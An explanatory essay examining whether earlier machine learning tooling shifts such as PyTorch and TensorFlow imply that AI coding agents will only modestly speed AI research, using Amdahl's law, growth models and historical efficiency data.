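# What past machine learning tooling shifts do and do not imply for AI coding assistance

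## Earlier machine learning tools, AI coding tools and the argument from precedent

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from data instead of following rules written by a person. To test most ideas in the field, researchers have to program them, train a model and look at the result. A tooling shift is the wide adoption of a tool that changes how researchers do this kind of routine work, and the field has had at least two. In the second half of the 2010s, most researchers moved to deep learning frameworks, software libraries such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch that automated some of the most tedious parts of the programming. Since about 2021, researchers have also taken up AI coding assistance, which uses language models to help write or run code.

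People disagree about how much AI coding assistance will speed up AI progress, and they often cite earlier tools as evidence. Frameworks made machine learning code much quicker to write, yet the field's progress did not visibly jump when they arrived. Some infer that language models will change little either. Others reply that a program which writes, runs and repairs code has little in common with a library. Judging between these views requires some idea of how machine learning researchers spend their time.

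### Six kinds of work

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks that staff at leading AI companies perform. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but whose entry for computer research scientists is far too vague to show which parts of the job a machine could do. The list has six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI has since used the same categories to classify the work its own researchers hand over to AI.

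A small project shows how these stages fit together. Suppose two researchers suspect that a language model could handle long documents with less computation if it related each word to only some of the other words, an approach called sparse attention. They *decide* to pursue this idea over three others and set aside a week of computing time. They *design* the test, choosing which words the model will relate to each other, how large a model to train, which ordinary model to compare it with, and what result would count as a success. Then they *build* it: they write the new attention code, fit it into an existing training program and prepare the data. They *run* the training on graphics processors (GPUs), watching for crashes and restarting when necessary. They *analyse* the results to work out whether the new model did better because of sparse attention or because of some unrelated setting.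 Finally, they *communicate* the finding to colleagues, who may want to try it on a bigger model, which would be a new decision.

The six do not take equal time. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Their accounts suggest that coming up with hypotheses is vital but quick, while coding and debugging take many hours, even for senior people with planning duties. One had spent at least a month writing variants of sparse attention. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before coding agents were in common use, but the accounts explain why a tool that helps only with building can feel to its user as if it speeds up research as a whole.

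### What a framework took off researchers' hands

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means measuring the network's error on some data, then nudging each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The derivative of the error with respect to each parameter gives that direction, and together these derivatives are called the gradient. For a long time, many researchers derived the gradient formulas by hand and then programmed them.

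Automatic differentiation removes that step. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Baydin and Pearlmutter, 2014) defines it as the mechanical transformation of numeric programs so that they calculate derivatives efficiently and accurately. The computer breaks the calculation into elementary operations such as additions and multiplications, each with a known derivative, and combines those derivatives by the chain rule. Reverse mode, the variant that matters for neural networks, starts from the error and works backwards, obtaining the derivatives for all parameters in a single sweep that takes a small multiple of the computation in the original calculation. Changing one parameter at a time and measuring how the error changes would need a separate run for every parameter, which is impractical for a network with millions of them.

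The smallest possible case comes from *Gradient Computation With PyTorch*, a tutorial from the University of Innsbruck. The model has one parameter, $\theta$. It predicts $\theta x$, the right answer is $y$, and the error is $E = (\theta x - y)^2$. Without automatic differentiation the researcher derives $dE/d\theta = 2x(\theta x - y)$ on paper and types it in:

```
E = (theta * x - y) ** 2
grad = 2 * x * (theta * x - y)
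theta = theta - 0.1 * grad
```

With $\theta = 1$, $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, the error is 1, the gradient is −4, and the update moves $\theta$ to 1.4. In PyTorch, once the researcher has marked `theta` as a parameter, the derivation disappears:

```
E = (theta * x - y) ** 2
E.backward()
theta.data -= 0.1 * theta.grad
```

The answer is again 1.4. Automating one line of calculus saves little, but the saving grows with the model. If the prediction is $\theta_2 \tanh(\theta_1 x)$, a network with two parameters and one nonlinearity, the derivative for $\theta_1$ alone becomes $2(\theta_2 \tanh(\theta_1 x) - y)\,\theta_2\,(1 - \tanh^2(\theta_1 x))\,x$. A real network has dozens of layers, and every change to the design used to require new derivations, with new chances of error. In the framework version, the researcher rewrites the line for `E`, and the call to `backward()` stays the same.

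Frameworks bundled this with other conveniences. *Symbolic Techniques for Deep Learning* (2020) describes PyTorch as a library that runs each operation immediately, in ordinary Python style, with automatic differentiation and GPU acceleration built in. TensorFlow at first made users lay out the whole calculation as a fixed graph before running it, which helped speed but made mistakes harder to find. In *PyTorch* (2019), Paszke, Lerer and colleagues aimed to give researchers the step-by-step style without losing performance. By the count in *Machine Learning in Python* (2020), PyTorch was the most-used deep learning library at all the major conferences in 2019, and TensorFlow and other rivals had added the step-by-step style too.

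Little of the underlying mathematics was new. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation is older than backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, and includes it as a special case. Yet Baydin and Pearlmutter found in 2014 that people in machine learning made little use of the available tools. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, their 2015 survey, still described the general technique as missing from the field's toolbox, though slowly being adopted. The shift to frameworks therefore took years, so there is no single date around which to look for its effect on the pace of progress.

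Tooling shifts of the same period included libraries for programming GPUs, pretrained models that researchers share and adapt instead of training their own from scratch, and notebooks, which combine live code and its results on one page.

### Completion, chat, agents

AI coding assistance arrived in three stages, all still in use. The first was completion, in which a language model proposes the next few words or lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. GitHub's Copilot made this common from 2021. Chat followed with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The programmer describes a problem in English, receives code and an explanation, copies the code into the project by hand, runs it, and pastes any error message back into the chat.

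A coding agent can edit and run code itself. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by delegation. A chatbot answers, whereas an agent takes on a task of several steps in which it inspects files, runs commands and changes documents. OpenAI released its agent Codex in April 2025, and the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. In the sparse attention project, a completion tool would finish a line the researcher had begun, and a chatbot would write the whole function. An agent could edit the training program, start a short run, read the crash report, fix the fault and compare the two models.

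Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, still preferred code completion to agents in October 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pointing to a spot in the code and typing a few letters gives the model more information, for less effort, than writing a paragraph of English. Agents had helped him little in writing nanochat, a compact and unusual program for building a chatbot. He had deliberately written his own code to synchronise gradients across eight GPUs instead of using PyTorch's standard method, and the models kept trying to restore the standard one.

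That judgement is now out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people directing the work and setting the priorities. Two months later, OpenAI put the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish unaided at 46%, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

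### The argument in four lines

In the same interview Patel gave a compact version of the case for expecting little. Compilers, better programming languages and linters (programs that flag suspicious code) all made programmers more productive, as Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, pointed out, and none of them set off an explosion. Applied to machine learning, the argument from precedent runs:

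- P1: Earlier tools greatly sped up a part of machine learning coding.
- P2: The pace of progress did not visibly jump.
- P3: AI coding assistance is a tool of the same kind.
- C: It will not make the pace jump either.

P1 and P2 are claims about history, which evidence can support or undermine. P3 applies that history to the present and is harder to test, because any two tools are alike in some ways and different in others. C follows only if AI coding assistance shares whatever kept frameworks from producing a jump. Perhaps frameworks had a modest effect because they helped with building and left the other five kinds of work as slow as before. In that case the precedent is a good guide to completion, which also helps mainly with building, but a poor guide to an agent that also runs and analyses experiments. Or perhaps frameworks did speed up the field, but gradually, while money, people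 and computing power were all increasing quickly. The speed-up would then have been hard to see, and the lack of a visible jump would be weak evidence that frameworks had little effect. Even if C is true, it rules out only a jump, and AI coding assistance could still bring a useful, steady gain.

Karpathy's own view is close to P3. He sees a continuum from code editors, syntax highlighting and type checking through search engines to today's agents, with the human doing a little less of the low-level work at each step. Patel was more careful with the analogy, comparing completion to a better compiler but putting the automation of the programmer in another category. Someone who accepts his distinction could hold that P3 was true of the tools of 2022 but has since become false.

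Mark Seemann, a programmer who writes about software design, approaches the comparison differently. In *Is AI the next layer of abstraction?*, Seemann (2026) responds to a claim he kept meeting, that AI is simply the next layer of abstraction after machine instructions, procedures and objects. He cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who held that the purpose of abstraction was to create a new level on which one can be exact. With some exceptions, a line in a programming language has a defined meaning, and a compiler translates it accordingly. A request in English has no such definition, and a language model may turn it into different programs on different days. Seemann allows that the claim depends on how one defines abstraction. If he is right, though, the difference does not help those who expect a jump. Code of uncertain meaning needs checking, which takes time, so AI coding assistance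 could be a new kind of tool and still save less labour than its speed at writing code suggests. Rejecting P3 therefore does not by itself refute C.

### Mundane tools or the start of something else

The field's own experts disagree. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed day-and-a-half workshop for people from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see the growing use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming. Others see it as a mundane extension of existing software, like programmers' move from machine code to modern languages or accountants' move from paper to spreadsheets. This second view matches P3 almost word for word.

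The organisers found that the two attitudes rested on different pictures of how automation proceeds. In one, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and an initial boost of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold and then a hundredfold because each improvement helps to produce the next. In a more pessimistic variant, AI's share of the work grows in the same way, but returns shrink and capabilities level off early. Others expected the tasks that AI cannot do to limit overall progress, or expected researchers to keep discovering that progress needs some new contribution from them. Someone who accepts the argument from precedent could hold any of these views except the first, in which growth is explosive.

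New evidence may not settle the matter, because both camps can interpret it to fit their views. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a limit on general intelligence, while optimists blamed clumsy software around the model and expected a quick fix. When AI automates more tasks, optimists see momentum, while sceptics say those were the easy tasks, simple to describe and to mark. The participants did agree that an extreme acceleration was possible and justified preparing now. Owen had found the same spread of views among the eight researchers. One called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound, while two expected that within five years agents would implement experiments from a plain-language description. OpenAI's account of its own agents suggests that the forecast about agents came true in about two years, but that forecast did not cover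 how much faster research would become as a result.

Ajeya Cotra, then a forecaster at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raised the objection from precedent to her own position in a 2023 essay for Planned Obsolescence, *AIs accelerating AI research*. She describes a loop in which researchers hand simple tasks to current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation can take on harder and more varied tasks, so it helps more with the one after. In a footnote, she asks why anyone should care, given that calculators, better programming languages and search engines have also made researchers more productive. She answers that machine learning models could bring bigger and broader gains than those tools, and that the gains could keep growing massively with each jump in scale.

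The three claims in that answer challenge the precedent to different degrees. Bigger gains alone would do little to weaken it, since automatic differentiation had already cut the labour of deriving gradients to almost nothing. Broader gains are a more serious challenge to P3, because they would reach kinds of work that a framework never touched. The claim about scale is the most serious, because training a larger network with PyTorch did not make PyTorch a better library, whereas a larger language model may well be a better assistant for the people building its successor. In 2023 Cotra could offer only anecdotes for any of this, including one about a researcher who put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down, and she said she wished for systematic data.

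## How a faster task becomes faster research

A tool can make one task ten times faster while barely speeding up research as a whole, so P1 and P2 can both be true. The task takes up only part of a researcher's week, and research also needs computing power, which the tool does not supply. AI capabilities would also still improve somewhat without new ideas, because companies keep training on more chips. The worked cases show how much the gain shrinks at each step, using illustrative time shares and speedups chosen to be plausible and easy to check.

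### Forty hours of work

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl set out how much faster a program runs on many processors when part of it has to run one step at a time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to people working with AI agents. Call the number of times faster a tool makes one kind of task the task speedup. The labour speedup is how many times faster researchers would have to work, without the tool, to match what they now do with it. If task $i$ takes a share $s_i$ of their time and gets $k_i$ times faster, then

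$$\text{labour speedup} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i / k_i}$$

The sum is the fraction of a week that the old week's work now takes.

Suppose researchers spend 15% of a forty-hour week deriving and programming gradients and doing similar chores, and a framework makes those chores ten times faster. The chores then take 36 minutes instead of six hours, while the other 34 hours of work stay the same. The week's work now takes 34.6 hours, a labour speedup of 1.16x. Even if the chores took no time at all, the speedup would be only 1.18x, so a better framework would hardly help. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, has a similar example, in which making one stage 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster.

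The maximum speedup rises slowly with the share of working time the tool affects. If a tool instantly did the work that takes up 30% of the week, the labour speedup would be 1/0.7, or 1.43x, and no further improvement to that tool could raise it.

A coding agent gets past this ceiling by reaching more kinds of work. Suppose it speeds up the same forty hours like this:

| Work | Hours before | Task speedup | Hours with the agent |
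|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 12 | 5x | 2.4 |
| Running experiments | 8 | 4x | 2.0 |
| Analysing results | 8 | 1.5x | 5.3 |
| Deciding, designing, communicating | 12 | 1.1x | 10.9 |
| Total | 40 | 1.94x | 20.6 |

The labour speedup is 1.94x, although the agent barely helps with deciding, designing and communicating, which make up 30% of the work. Those tasks now fill more than half of the shortened week, so further gains depend mostly on them. If building took no time at all, the labour speedup would rise only to 2.19x. If building stayed as it is and the speedup on the other tasks rose from 1.1x to 1.5x, the labour speedup would be 2.26x.

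Amdahl's law assumes that tasks follow one another, but real work overlaps. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that a faster generator saves no time if its output was already waiting for a mandatory review or a slot on a shared tool. Researchers often write the next experiment while the current one trains. If the GPUs are busy until Thursday, finishing the code on Tuesday instead of Wednesday doesn't start the next experiment any sooner.

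### Adding computing power

Suppose research input equals the square root of labour times the square root of experiment computing, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. Doubling either labour or experiment computing alone then multiplies research input by about 1.41, and doubling both doubles research input. If a tool speeds up labour while experiment computing stays fixed, research input is multiplied by the square root of the labour speedup.

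Research input here produces software progress, the rate at which better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given capability. Overall progress is the growth in AI capability from software progress and added computing together. If software supplies half of overall progress, a given percentage increase in software progress raises overall progress by half that percentage.

| | Framework | 30% of time free | Agent |
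|---|---|---|---|
| Labour speedup | 1.16x | 1.43x | 1.94x |
| Pace of software progress | 1.075x | 1.20x | 1.39x |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.04x | 1.10x | 1.20x |

Here, a tenfold task speedup makes the field 4% faster, so a year's worth of progress arrives about 13 days early. Nobody could have seen a change this small in the data, because estimates of progress are too uncertain. A February 2026 review by Epoch AI put software progress at around 10x a year, with an 80% credible interval from 2x to 50x. A framework that made progress 7.5% faster would turn 10x a year into about 12x, well within that interval. P2 would therefore be expected whether frameworks gave no help or about this much.

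*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from April 2026, applies the same steps to a guess about real companies. It estimates an engineering speedup of about 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.2x in overall progress, because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input, and software is only one component of progress. Taking the square root of 1.6 and using the essay's figure of 60–80% for software's share of progress gives 1.16x to 1.21x. This treats engineering as all of the labour, so a stricter calculation would give a slightly lower result.

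Software's share of progress may be slightly higher than the assumed half. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training computing each year, while training computing has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Adding these gains on a logarithmic scale puts software's share at about 54%. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. If software's share were 70%, the framework would speed up overall progress by 1.05x and the agent by 1.27x.

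Gains from software are also hard to separate from gains from computing power, because some algorithms help mainly at large scale. In a comparison described by Epoch AI, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than the older LSTM network when training took $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times more efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Part of what looks like software progress therefore comes from buying more chips, and faster researchers would not have produced that part sooner.

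### A lead that stops growing

These figures describe the pace just after researchers adopt a tool. What happens in later years depends on whether new ideas get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, the inverse of the training computing that a given capability needs, and let $R$ be research input. In a simple form of the model,

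$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = A^{-b} R$$

The left side is the growth rate of $A$. If $b$ is positive, each further 1% improvement in $A$ takes more research than the last.

Suppose hiring and chip purchases make $R$ grow at a steady rate $g_R$. Software can grow steadily only if $A^b$ grows as fast as $R$, since otherwise the right side would rise or fall. $A^b$ grows $b$ times as fast as $A$, so the steady growth rate of software is $g_R/b$.

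Now a tool arrives that multiplies $R$ by a fixed number $m$, once and for good:

- On the first day, software grows $m$ times as fast as before.
- The extra growth pushes $A^b$ above its old path. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and growth begins to slow.
- Growth is back at $g_R/b$ when $A^b$ stands $m$ times above its old path, which means that $A$ stands $m^{1/b}$ times above it.

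The tool made $R$ larger but did not lastingly raise its growth rate, so growth returns to its old rate. Economists call a one-time gain like this a level effect, and a lasting rise in the growth rate a growth effect.

Cunningham and colleagues take research input and software efficiency each to have roughly tripled every year, which implies that $b$ is about 1. The equation then reduces to $\dot{A} = R$, and after $t$ years software efficiency with the tool is $m - (m-1)/3^t$ times what it would be without it. For the framework, $m$ is 1.075, so software is 5% ahead after one year, 6.7% after two, and never more than 7.5%. When software efficiency triples every year, a 7.5% lead is about 24 days of ordinary progress. An agent that had the speedups in the table and never improved would eventually put software 39% ahead, or about 110 days.

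The number of days does not depend on $b$. With a larger $b$, the tool raises $A$ by less, but $A$ also grows more slowly, and the two effects cancel, leaving a lead of $\ln m / g_R$ years. This helps because estimates of $b$ are poor. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains, they come from years when computing was also growing fast, which makes the contribution of research hard to isolate. A tool that raises research input by 7.5% is equivalent to the 24 days of hiring and chip-buying that would have raised it by the same amount. In a field where research input grew by only 10% a year, the same tool would be equivalent to about nine months.

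The temporary speedup is even smaller if people adopt the tool gradually. If researchers had switched to frameworks evenly over five years, software progress would have been little more than 1% faster during those years, and then would have returned to its usual pace.

Even a tool that accelerates progress may produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They consider software whose total computing cost is the sum of two processes, only one of which AI helps improve. If each process accounts for half the cost and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of 1.8, and further reductions depend mostly on the other process. This is Amdahl's law applied to computing costs. A lasting growth effect would require research input to grow faster year after year, which might happen if the tool kept improving along with the models it helps build.

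### When researchers change what they do

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, but people do more of a task when it takes less time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites a 1988 reply to Amdahl by John Gustafson, who observed that people given more processors often work on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Researchers with a coding agent may likewise test six versions of sparse attention instead of two.

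Suppose that researchers with the agent still divide their 40-hour week as before, spending 12 hours on building, 8 on running, 8 on analysing and 12 on the rest. Without the agent, the same work would take 60, 32, 12 and 13.2 hours, a total of 117.2. By that measure they are 2.93 times as productive.

That overstates the gain, because the extra work is worth less than the work they would have done anyway. If the first two versions of sparse attention were the promising ones, four more add some value, but less than twice what the first two did. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research tasks as complements, so an abundance of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. In that model, the labour speedup ranges from Amdahl's 1.94x, if extra code is worthless without matching decisions and analysis, to 2.39x, if dividing the week as before is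 the best choice. The higher figure would lift the agent's effect on overall progress from 1.20x to about 1.27x.

The same shift distorts people's reports of their own productivity. When asked how AI has changed it, they tend to consider how long their current work would take without AI. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, the answer might be 3x to 20x, because current work includes many tasks that people chose because AI is good at them, or that they could not have done without it. The essay proposes asking instead how much faster people would have to work without the tools to be indifferent between that speed and having them. Its estimate is 1.6x, which corresponds to the labour speedup in the formula. Using the larger number would make the forecast far too high.

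Lower code quality can reduce the speedup below the Amdahl's law estimate. The essay describes AI-written code as generally sloppier, less reliable and less well understood, but argues that much AI research can tolerate this. If checking the agent's work adds three hours to the shortened week, the speedup falls from 1.94x to 1.69x.

Faster labour may also speed up research less than the formula suggests. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that two research teams may make the same discovery, whereas a factory owner who doubles every input can always double output. This is a minor problem for a framework, which makes existing researchers faster without adding anyone to coordinate. It should be a bigger problem for a company that runs hundreds of agents in parallel.

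### How much labour matters

The exponent of 0.5 on labour is a guess about how much labour matters at present, and research budgets offer one way to check it. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard result that if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for its research, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that computing takes between 59% and 75% of research spending at leading companies, which leaves labour an exponent of about one third. A researcher on Google's Gemini models, whose remark appears in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, thought the programme might go five times faster with ten times the computing, which implies similar exponents of 0.7 on computing and 0.3 on labour.

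Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives labour more weight, with exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes for simplicity that experiment computing is the only input, in which case no labour-saving tool would speed up software progress. With a labour exponent between one third and 0.55, the agent makes software progress 1.25 to 1.44 times faster and the framework makes it 1.05 to 1.08 times faster. A smaller labour exponent would make the historical case for P2 even easier to explain.

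Tadepalli also questions whether computing would stay fixed. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so their company has good reason to buy proportionally more computing. If experiment computing rose by the same 1.94x as labour, software progress would speed up by 1.94x instead of 1.39x. Whether to credit the whole increase to the tool is partly a matter of definition, since the company also has to pay for the extra chips.

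### Whether labour can replace computing

A further assumption is that the exponents stay the same as labour becomes more plentiful. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is exactly 1 in the square-root formula. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits output.

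Both directions are easy to imagine in the sparse attention project. With more time to think, the researchers could design smaller experiments, stop unpromising runs early and find bugs before they waste a week of training. But if sparse attention behaves differently in a large model, they will eventually need the GPUs to train one, however much time they have to think.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from what companies buy. They used data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee, as buyers do when one input can readily replace the other. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.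 Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages because the models had grown so much. The estimate then fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

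Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing. In the version with large experiments, this puts training computing on both sides of the regression, which almost guarantees a close fit and leaves little variation for wages to explain. The higher figure drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which implies complements, in one of their own checks that calculates computing prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

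How much this uncertainty matters depends on the size of the labour speedup. The next table gives labour and computing equal weight at the starting point and keeps computing fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Software progress with the agent (labour 1.94x) | Software progress with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.44x | no limit |
| 1 | 1.39x | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.38x | 32x |
| 0.7 | 1.36x | about 6x |
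| 0.5 | 1.32x | 2x |
| 0 | 1.00x | 1x |

The agent's effect is nearly the same at any elasticity from 0.5 upwards, and the framework's varies even less. The dispute over the elasticity therefore matters little for tools that double researchers' output, unless the elasticity is close to zero. It matters for AI that replaces researchers altogether, because the pace of research could be capped at twice today's or have no limit, depending on the elasticity.

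The 0.7 in the table is an estimate for American manufacturing that sceptics of very fast AI progress have cited. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the figure for AI research is probably higher, between 0.83 and 1. It points out that such estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and that they don't account for workers becoming smarter. AI researchers also have options that a washing-machine factory lacks, such as testing an idea on a small model first. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

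Forethought also argues against the near-zero estimate. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and it apparently has not. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence about where the true figure lies between 0.5 and 1. Some of the measured progress may have come from the larger runs themselves, as the comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this point but expects the effect to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for computing to grow much.

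Experiments could settle more of this than company accounts can. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. Without such data, some forecasters infer the labour speedup from the pace of progress, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Any error in the exponents they assume carries over into the estimate.

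## What the record of earlier tools shows

The premise that earlier tools greatly sped up part of machine learning coding (P1) is very likely true, although hardly anyone measured the speedup. The premise that the pace of progress did not visibly jump (P2) mostly holds up too, but it proves less than it seems to, because only a very large jump would have been visible.

### Evidence that frameworks saved time

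The best evidence for P1 is that researchers who use automatic differentiation no longer derive gradients by hand, which is clear without timing studies. Paszke and colleagues call the old work of computing derivatives a "daunting labor" and write that automating it made it much easier to try out different approaches. But they called PyTorch's own effect on ease of use hard to measure, and instead counted how often preprints mentioned PyTorch and its rivals. Those counts suggest which tools researchers preferred, but they don't measure how many hours the tools saved.

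Other papers from the period rely on assertion or proxies. *Fathom* (2016), which presents a set of deep learning programs for testing hardware, calls the frameworks' shared libraries of fast GPU code a "productivity multiplier" but gives no multiple. *Ivy* (2021), which describes a software layer that sits on top of several frameworks, reports that a motion-planning demo took about 5% as many lines of code as it would have taken to make the demo work in every framework without Ivy. But few people would write a demo for every framework, and lines of code don't measure time spent. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) reviews earlier comparisons of frameworks, which timed training steps, counted images processed and measured energy use. These comparisons measured the computer's performance rather than the programmer's speed.

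The largest claimed gain comes from *Historical Impact of Deep Learning Frameworks*, a set of study notes from 1cademy. It reports that programming a deep network took several months in 2012 and now takes a dozen lines. If that means three months of work now takes a day, the task speedup is about 60x. Some of that gain doesn't come from tools, since the person writing the dozen lines today already knows which design works.

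For at least one group, writing a neural network from scratch took considerably less time than learning enough about TensorFlow and PyTorch to use them. *Array Languages Make Neural Networks Fast* (2019) describes how they wrote the network in SAC, a language for calculations on arrays of numbers, and programmed the backward pass by hand. They warn that the result is hard to generalise and that familiarity with a tool matters. Researchers also need to learn a framework only once, so one who builds fifty networks saves many times the hours spent learning it.

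By Amdahl's law, the exact task speedup matters much less than the share of the week spent on the chores, which the worked example put at 15%. None of these sources measured that share, and it may have been higher for the academics of the time. Horace He, who had interned on the PyTorch team, wrote in The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* that researchers typically used fewer than eight GPUs and were limited by how quickly they could implement new ideas. If so, labour mattered more to their research than it does at a large AI company today, and a framework would have raised their overall progress by more than the 4% in the worked example.

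### How large a jump would have to be

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked software progress over the years in which frameworks spread. They compared 16 network designs by the number of arithmetic operations each needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, reached that accuracy with 44 times fewer operations, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

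Suppose that a framework had made this progress 7.5% faster, as in the worked example, and had kept it up for three years. A 44-fold gain over seven years comes to about 5.1x every three years. At the faster pace it would have been 5.7x, so models would have ended up about 13% more efficient than without the framework. Even that is generous, because a one-time tool produces a level effect and its boost to the growth rate fades. The same calculation for stronger tools, with labour and computing weighted equally as before, gives:

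| Labour speedup | Pace of software progress | Efficiency after three years, compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16x (framework) | 1.075x | 1.13x |
| 1.43x (30% of time free) | 1.20x | 1.4x |
| 1.94x (agent) | 1.39x | 1.9x |
| 4x | 2x | 5.1x |

Hernandez and Brown's own checks give an idea of how much measurement choices alone can change an efficiency estimate. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the data but reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If the original training had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain over seven years would have been 30x instead of 44x, a difference of about 1.5x. Changing how quickly the training steps shrink often raised a model's measured efficiency by 2x to 4x without meaningfully changing its final accuracy.

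Choices like these could easily hide a gap of 1.13x or 1.4x, and perhaps one of 1.9x. To stand out clearly, a tool would have to double the pace of software progress for three years, which would require making researchers four times as productive. So the record is good evidence that frameworks had no effect of that size, but it is not evidence that they had no effect, and we can't use it to distinguish a gain of 5% from one of 20%.

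The data also cannot show whether TensorFlow changed the pace of progress, because only two efficiency records came before its release and four after. Of the 16 designs, six set a new record: AlexNet in 2012, GoogLeNet in 2014, MobileNet and ShuffleNet in 2017, a second ShuffleNet in 2018 and EfficientNet in 2019. None came in 2015 or 2016, when researchers were starting to use TensorFlow, which Google released in November 2015. Going by these publication years, efficiency grew about 2.1x a year up to 2014 and 1.6x a year from then on, which could suggest that frameworks slowed progress. But with the shorter AlexNet run as the starting point, the earlier figure drops to 1.7x and the slowdown almost disappears.

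Counting operations also leaves out some of the ways frameworks are most likely to help. Hernandez and Brown did not count gains from faster GPU code or from keeping GPUs busier, and they looked only at the final training run, not at everything a team spends before it. The omission can be large. For a harder accuracy target, they found a 10x fall in operations, while entrants in the DawnBench competition cut the price of reaching the same target by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. Better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware all contributed to that price drop.

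Records for language models are no better suited to the purpose. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. Progress 7.5% faster would shorten eight months to 7.4, well within that interval. The paper's main model also assumes a single constant exponential trend for the whole period, so its result could not have shown a burst of progress of any size. In the review that put software progress at around 10x a year, Epoch AI reports that the error bars on published estimates for pre-training, the main stage of training a language model, run from about 1.1x to 300x a year.

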